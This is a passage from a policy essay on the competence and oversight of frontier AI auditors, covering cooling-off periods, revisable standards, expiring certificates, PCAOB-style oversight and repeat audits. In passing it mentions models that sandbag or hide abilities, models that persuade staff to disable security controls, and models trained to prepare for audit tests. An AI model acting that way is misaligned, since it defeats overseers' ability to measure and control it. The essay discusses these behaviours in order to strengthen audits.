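| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 24 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Someone who waited two years would therefore miss six or seven releases.

How much current knowledge a person loses depends on their job. Suppose 80% of a model tester's knowledge is perishable, but only 20% of a governance auditor's, with a half-life of 12 months in both cases. After two years without further learning, the tester's knowledge would be 40% current and the governance auditor's 85%. Gomez and colleagues also judge that conclusions about models go out of date fastest and conclusions about governance slowest. A regulator could therefore require a long cooling-off period for governance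 auditors with little loss of skill, and a much shorter one for model testers.

Sympathy for a former employer could do the most damage in the lead auditor's role, which involves weighing the evidence and signing the report. Fortunately, the lead auditor probably depends less on the newest testing techniques. A narrow technical role is safer, but a tester can still protect old colleagues by not trying very hard, so a second tester with no ties to the company should repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who runs the audit.

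### Secrets, shares and friendships

A waiting period between jobs protects secrets by giving them time to go out of date. When the former prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to advise Anthropic, the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to official information. It reasoned that the gap made any relevant information less likely to be current, though nobody could easily show that all of it was obsolete. An auditor's skills may well go out of date along with the secrets. If knowledge of how a developer tests its newest model is both the secret and the skill, a waiting period can't make it outdated as a secret while keeping it current as a skill. Confidentiality agreements are a better remedy, because they can forbid someone to reveal a company's plans while leaving them free to use a general technique.

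A former employee who still owned stock in a developer after two years would have as much reason as before to want a favorable audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose indirect conflicts. They also say that other team members should disclose any equity they hold. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is stricter and excludes anyone with direct equity in a company from evaluating it.

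Brundage and colleagues are more lenient because many frontier AI experts own such shares, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Selling the shares can also be hard because many of the companies are private. A public institute may be better able to insist on restrictions. UK government records show that AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, agreed to limits on his investments when he was appointed in June 2023.

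Nobody seems to have measured how quickly friendships stop affecting an auditor's judgement. A two-year waiting period may be far too long for someone who spent three months at a company and too short for someone who helped found it. A period based on how long the person worked there and how senior they were would make more sense.

### Barring people only from their former host

A regulator could apply the cooling-off period only to audits of the company where a person had worked. They could audit other developers during that time, so their general skills would stay in use. Only their knowledge of the former company's systems would go out of date.

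Suppose an audit firm has 12 model testers and always has two of them on four-month secondments, about long enough to see one major release. If it staggers the postings, one tester returns every two months, or six a year, and each tester goes once every two years. With a one-year cooling-off period, six of the ten testers at the firm are restricted at any time. If those six worked at different developers, barring them only from auditing their former hosts would leave nine of the ten available for each audit, while barring them from auditing any developer would leave four.

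The firm would also always have someone who had returned within the past two months. With a half-life of 12 months, at least 89% of that person's perishable knowledge would still be current. Colleagues could learn from them as far as confidentiality allowed, so the firm could stay up to date even though testers' own experience was often more than a year old.

This narrower bar has weaknesses. An auditor may be too kind to a former employer's competitors after leaving on bad terms, or too harsh on them after leaving on good terms. The NRC's definition of objectivity covers both problems. An auditor who owned shares in a former employer could also profit from a damaging report on a competitor, so the ban on shareholdings should cover every developer in the market. The patent study suggests that people may also go easy on any company that might hire them, though the credit-rating study found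 no such effect.

The loss of staff time may be the greater obstacle. The imaginary firm is without a sixth of its testers at any moment, and METR already warns that it may have to skip models for lack of capacity. Developers would also have to spend time giving visitors access, supervision and real work. Small firms could begin with visits of a few weeks, like METR's at Anthropic, timed for the testing of a new model.

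## Can a standard be written so that it keeps up?

Tests with planted flaws and postings to developers can keep individual auditors up to date, but regulators, courts and customers still need a written rule on who may audit. That rule has to stay the same long enough for people to rely on it, but change when audit methods do.

### What fixed standards do well

A fixed standard keeps out people who are plainly unqualified. Anyone can set up an AI audit firm, and a developer in a hurry might hire it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires four years' work in IT or data protection. This requirement excludes people with no relevant background and takes a few minutes to check, though it won't identify the best auditors.

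Fixed standards also make audits easier to compare. If two developers' auditors met the same requirements and followed the same steps, a difference between their reports probably reflects a difference between the developers. If each auditor qualified in its own way, the difference could just as easily come from the auditors.

Courts and buyers also need a standard they can rely on. The Illinois Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and after an accident a judge may have to decide whether an auditor had it. A published standard gives the judge a benchmark. A hospital buying a chatbot probably can't assess the auditor, so it can only ask for a certificate. A standard also lets careful auditors show that they did what their profession expected.

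A common standard also makes it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 70% chance of catching a particular flaw. The chance that at least one would miss it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and a company that could consult all five before hiring might choose one that missed it. If a standard raised every auditor's detection rate to 90%, the chance of at least one miss would fall to 41%.

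Rules that rarely change are also harder to lobby against. Every revision, even a sensible one, gives developers another opportunity to weaken the text, and they can afford to send experts to every meeting, which most charities and small audit firms can't.

These benefits depend on the standard having some connection with ability. Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that people who must meet a target will work on the target and neglect its purpose. For instance, a rule requiring 24 hours of training creates a market for courses that last exactly 24 hours.

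### Lasting principles and a changing annex

A standard can combine stability with change by putting lasting principles in the main text and current techniques in an annex that a committee revises every few months. Brundage and colleagues recommend durable goals with evolving practices. Their model is AS 1000, which describes financial auditors' responsibilities in general terms. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

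A principle might require model testers to be able to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it. The annex for early 2027 might require them to try training the model on a few correct answers, the technique that exposed a sandbagging model in AISI's exercise. If models learned to defeat that technique, the committee would replace it without changing the principle.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, also favour principles, citing accounting research that links them to better auditing, but they expect any workable standard to include some detailed rules. One of their examples concerns transparency. If a rule requires companies to announce whether they used a particular safety method, companies will use that method and do no more. A principle that companies must disclose how they assured safety lets them use a newer method,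 and outsiders can still judge whether it was good enough.

Accounting may be too favourable a comparison, though. Financial auditors interpret general principles using generations of shared practice, but model testers have only a few years of it. Two honest testers could easily disagree about how much effort is enough to rule out a hidden ability.

A busy auditor may also treat the annex as the whole standard and do only what it lists, so it would need to include some open-ended investigation. Developers can read the annex too, and could use a detailed list of techniques for the next six months to prepare for the tests. The public annex should therefore describe types of test and leave out the specific tasks.

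Revisions will be quick only if the AI annex has its own approval process. The American nuclear code allows inspectors to use any method that achieves the required results, yet it still lags behind new equipment. If changes to the annex needed the same votes as a new ISO standard, each one could take more than two years.

A law or standard can help or hinder this design by how it refers to other documents. ISO/IEC 42006 relies on particular editions of other documents, so it stays tied to those editions after newer ones appear. The Illinois Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without a date, so auditors could use a new annex as soon as the profession accepted it. The disadvantage is that whoever writes the annex could then change a legal duty without a vote in the legislature.

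### Certificates that expire

Nuclear inspectors had to requalify every three years to detect one type of crack. A fixed interval like this is easy to administer, but it doesn't adjust when methods change. If a test became useless two months after an auditor passed it, a one-year certificate would remain valid for another ten months.

A certificate could instead lapse when a particular event occurs, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. For example, a certificate in testing AI models' cyber abilities could name the simulated networks on which the holder qualified, and lapse once the strongest models can take over all of them every time.

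Someone then has to decide when a method has stopped working. OpenAI declared that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, and METR warned about the upper limit of its own time horizons. Both were probably right, but a developer shouldn't be able to suspend its auditor's certificate by announcing that a test is obsolete. An independent body should decide, and give auditors a few months to requalify.

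Letting qualifications expire could leave too few auditors, even when the expiry is justified. On average, 57% of nuclear inspectors passed their three-yearly retest. If a country had 40 qualified model testers and all of them had to requalify at once, that pass rate would leave about 23. A regulator can avoid this by staggering the dates when qualifications expire on a schedule, but if they expire because a method that everyone uses has failed, all the testers have to requalify at the same time.

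### Does continuing education work?

ISO/IEC 42006 already requires professional development, but there seems to be no study of whether courses help AI auditors find more flaws. Evidence from other fields is not encouraging. Extra training barely improved nuclear inspectors' results in blind tests, and the link between doctors' quarterly assessments and patient deaths doesn't show that the assessments improved care.

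Required training hours are a weak measure of competence, since an auditor can meet them by attending a conference without learning anything. Auditors would probably learn more from exercises in which they look for flaws and then find out what they missed. These exercises would also show which auditors had fallen behind.

Timing matters as well as content. Suppose perishable knowledge has a half-life of 12 months, and a yearly course restores 80% of whatever is missing. Let x be the share that is current just after the course. Half of it remains a year later, so in a steady cycle

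x = x/2 + 0.8(1 − x/2)

which gives x ≈ 0.89. The auditor's perishable knowledge is 89% current after each course but only 44% current just before the next one.

The course could instead be split into four quarterly sessions, each restoring a third of what the auditor is missing. The total effort is similar, since four such sessions in a row would also restore about 80%. The auditor's knowledge would then range from 64% just before each session to 76% just after it. The peak is lower, but a company audited at the worst time of year gets a much better-informed auditor.

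### Specialist endorsements

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialists in areas such as capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so newcomers could gain experience.

The main advantage of separate endorsements is that a standards body could revise one without changing the rest. If new hacking tools made the cybersecurity test obsolete, biosecurity specialists would keep their qualifications. A buyer could also see whether a team had the right specialists, which a single certificate for "AI auditors" can't show.

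But each endorsement needs its own test. A test needs at least 14 flaws to show an 80% detection rate, so six tests would need at least 84, plus a similar number of sound cases. That is a lot of material to create and keep secret for what might be a few dozen candidates in each speciality.

Specialists can also miss problems that involve more than one field. If a model can persuade an employee to switch off a security control, the persuasion specialist and the information security specialist might each assume that the other had checked for it. A new kind of risk will have no endorsement at first, so the rules should let a lead auditor bring in an expert without one.

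### A board that keeps revising the rules

Manheim and colleagues think it is a mistake to write one standard and then move on to the next. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images, so an audit standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. They also object to the growing number of inconsistent standards, because nobody has the authority to say when one has replaced another.

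They want a permanent board of people who build and perform audits, with cooperation from regulators and industry. They compare it with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which gives American accountants guidance whenever a new kind of problem arises. The US workplace safety regulator similarly publishes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases.

An AI auditor might ask such a board whether tests of a chatbot still support a safety claim after the company connects the chatbot to its email system. The board could publish an answer within weeks, and other auditors could follow it. A formal revision could come later, once the board had seen enough cases to write a general rule.

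Manheim and colleagues go further and call the creation of fixed auditing standards actively harmful. That is too strong for rules on auditors' competence, because some of them remain sound as AI changes. For example, requiring an experienced colleague to watch a new auditor at work did not become harmful when ChatGPT gained the ability to read images. But the criticism does fit a rule that names a particular test, since an auditor could comply with it and still give false reassurance.

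A permanent board doesn't guarantee speed either. They acknowledge that the US standards agency NIST routinely updates its cryptography standards, but that standards and regulation haven't kept up with the use of digital securities. They also concede that a board alone would not prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. A board that only gives guidance can't find out whether auditors follow it.

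### An overseer with power over auditors

Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards for frontier AI auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. For serious violations, it could withdraw accreditation, impose fines or refer the case for enforcement. A government would have the final say over its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which matters when developers are competing for the same experts.

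To make capture harder, they want funding from several sources and substantial representation from outside the AI and audit industries. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that none of them controls the overseer alone.

Members of Congress have proposed a more conventional approach. Their June 2026 discussion draft would have the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private organisations are inherently more agile than a federal regulator. That may be true of the auditors, but CAISI would still have to know enough to license them. The draft would allow CAISI special powers to hire technical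 experts and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That money would also have to cover CAISI's other work.

The states have done less. Virginia has told officials to study licensed verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Illinois requires audits, but its Act gives no state body an explicit right to see unredacted reports, so officials could struggle to check an auditor's work even if they suspected it was poor.

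### The PCAOB's record

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine parts of some of each firm's audits. The most widely used measure is the share of those audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

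According to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026), the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23%. The table combines Jha's figures with earlier ones from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
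| Big Four, US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | Not reported | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | Not reported | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | Not reported | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | Not reported | 76% | 58% |

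Inspection results show how much the quality of work can vary within a licensed profession. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 deficiency rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, two of the six largest firms, compared with 5% each at Deloitte and EY. All four work under the same American auditing standards. The comparison is rough because the PCAOB picks particular audits and risk areas, so its results may not represent a firm's work as a whole. The Center for Audit Quality speaks for the audit profession, but its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* is right to stress this limitation.

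The rates have also moved too fast to be a simple measure of competence. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, then fell to 8% by 2025. Thousands of accountants are unlikely to have become that much worse and then that much better in five years, so the choice of audits and the strictness of the inspectors probably matter too.

George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects that the latest improvement partly reflects weaker oversight, but calls this explanation speculative. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), Kramer calculates that the Big Four rate would have been 14% to 17% if the recent trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, and Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced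 all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed any.

The timing doesn't settle the matter. The PCAOB's new chair took office in February 2026, after the year of the inspections, and preliminary results published in 2025 had already shown an improvement. But the final reports on the Big Four date from May to July 2026, so the new board could still have changed them. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions also fell, from 51 to 37 in 2025, and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. The PCAOB had finished most of those 37 cases before its previous chair was forced out in July 2025.

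An AI overseer could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it drops after a firm objects. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). This encourages firms to fix problems but hides from clients which firms had them.

A deficiency rate would be of little use for frontier AI because there would be so few audits. The PCAOB examined 64 Deloitte audits and found three deficient. Even if those audits were a random sample, the firm's true rate could be between about 1% and 13%. If an AI overseer examined one audit at each of six developers and found one deficient, the true rate could be between under 1% and 64%.

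A clean inspection also doesn't prove that an auditor would have caught a serious problem. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked evidence, not necessarily that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. An AI auditor could likewise document every step and still miss a sandbagging model.

### Repeating the audit

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Both are better tests of an auditor's work than checking the paperwork, but the results need careful interpretation.

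High agreement can be misleading when most systems pass. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 systems and each reports a serious problem in ten of them. If they picked those ten at random, they would still agree on about 82 systems, mostly because both would pass them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the auditors agree on 86 systems, κ is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They both reported a problem in only three of those 86.

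Repeating an audit with a second auditor can also give an estimate of how many flaws both auditors missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the first auditor finds eight flaws in a company, the second finds six, and four are the same. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second auditor's six flaws are half of the total, which would be 12. The two auditors found ten different flaws between them, so about two remain.

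The real number will be higher if the two auditors tend to miss the same flaws, which is possible even when their findings agree perfectly. An overseer should therefore choose a second auditor with different training.

The second auditor must also examine the same version of the model without having read the first report. The developer would have to preserve the old model and its surrounding software, and its staff would have to set aside time for both audits. Because so few auditors are available, an overseer could start by repeating only parts of an audit, such as one important test or a sample of transcripts.

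### Who would set the tests and keep them secret?

Frontier developers are the obvious source of realistic test cases because they see new kinds of failure first. Anthropic's researchers have already built many models with planted flaws. But a developer that wrote the qualifying test would know what auditors had practised on. It might also unintentionally choose kinds of flaw that its own models don't have.

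A safer arrangement would be for several developers, public institutes and universities to submit cases, and for the overseer to choose and alter them in private so that no contributor would know which were in use. Developers could comment on whether a case was realistic but would have no vote on the pass mark.

Keeping the cases secret would take more than confidentiality agreements. Manheim and colleagues warn that a model can prepare for a test by training on similar questions, even if the exact ones never leak. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest adding distinctive data to the material so auditors can later check whether a model has learned it. This would only detect a leak, so the overseer would still need replacement cases.

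The money could come from a compulsory levy on developers. Illinois lawmakers have agreed to charge large frontier developers proportional fees to cover the cost of running the Act, according to The X Radio. A levy is better than voluntary contributions, which a developer could withdraw after a critical report. But the overseer's budget also needs protection from politicians, as the SEC's cuts to the PCAOB show.

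Developers can influence the rules without paying for anything. The X Radio reports that amendments to the Illinois bill clarified auditors' qualifications in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028. Companies facing an audit therefore already take part in deciding who may audit them, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic weakened the bill, since it's reasonable to object to vague qualifications. An overseer should publish developers' comments on its competence rules and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

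### Small firms and the 2028 deadline

A demanding qualification would burden small audit firms the most. If a full test occupied four testers for half a year, a firm with only four would earn nothing in that time, while a firm with 200 could easily spare them. An overseer that wants small firms to survive should keep the tasks short and pay some of the cost.

Lawsuits are also a greater risk for small firms. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor's fee may be tiny compared with the harm a frontier model could cause, so a sensible firm might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, but warn against leaving nobody liable. The federal draft would also shield auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Such protection needs a written standard, because a court has to know which practices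 qualify.

The shortage of auditors may be less severe in Illinois than the number of skilled testers suggests. If six developers each needed a team of ten for three months a year, the audits would take 15 person-years of work annually, and people who know how to audit management systems could do much of it. The federal draft calls for audits twice a year, which could double the figure. Finding enough model testers with no ties to the developer being audited would still be difficult. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

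There is too little time to write a conventional standard for model testers before the Illinois duty begins. If ISO/IEC started in January 2027 and took as long as it did over ISO/IEC 42006, it would publish the standard in mid-2029, more than a year too late. A short set of principles with a provisional annex could be ready sooner. Existing auditors could qualify temporarily based on past work if they took a practical test within a year or so.

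The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) also requires the state's emergency management agency to report by January 2029, and every year after that, on any changes it recommends to the Act. By then the agency should have seen some of the first audit reports, and could propose a more precise test of auditors' competence than experience employing experts.
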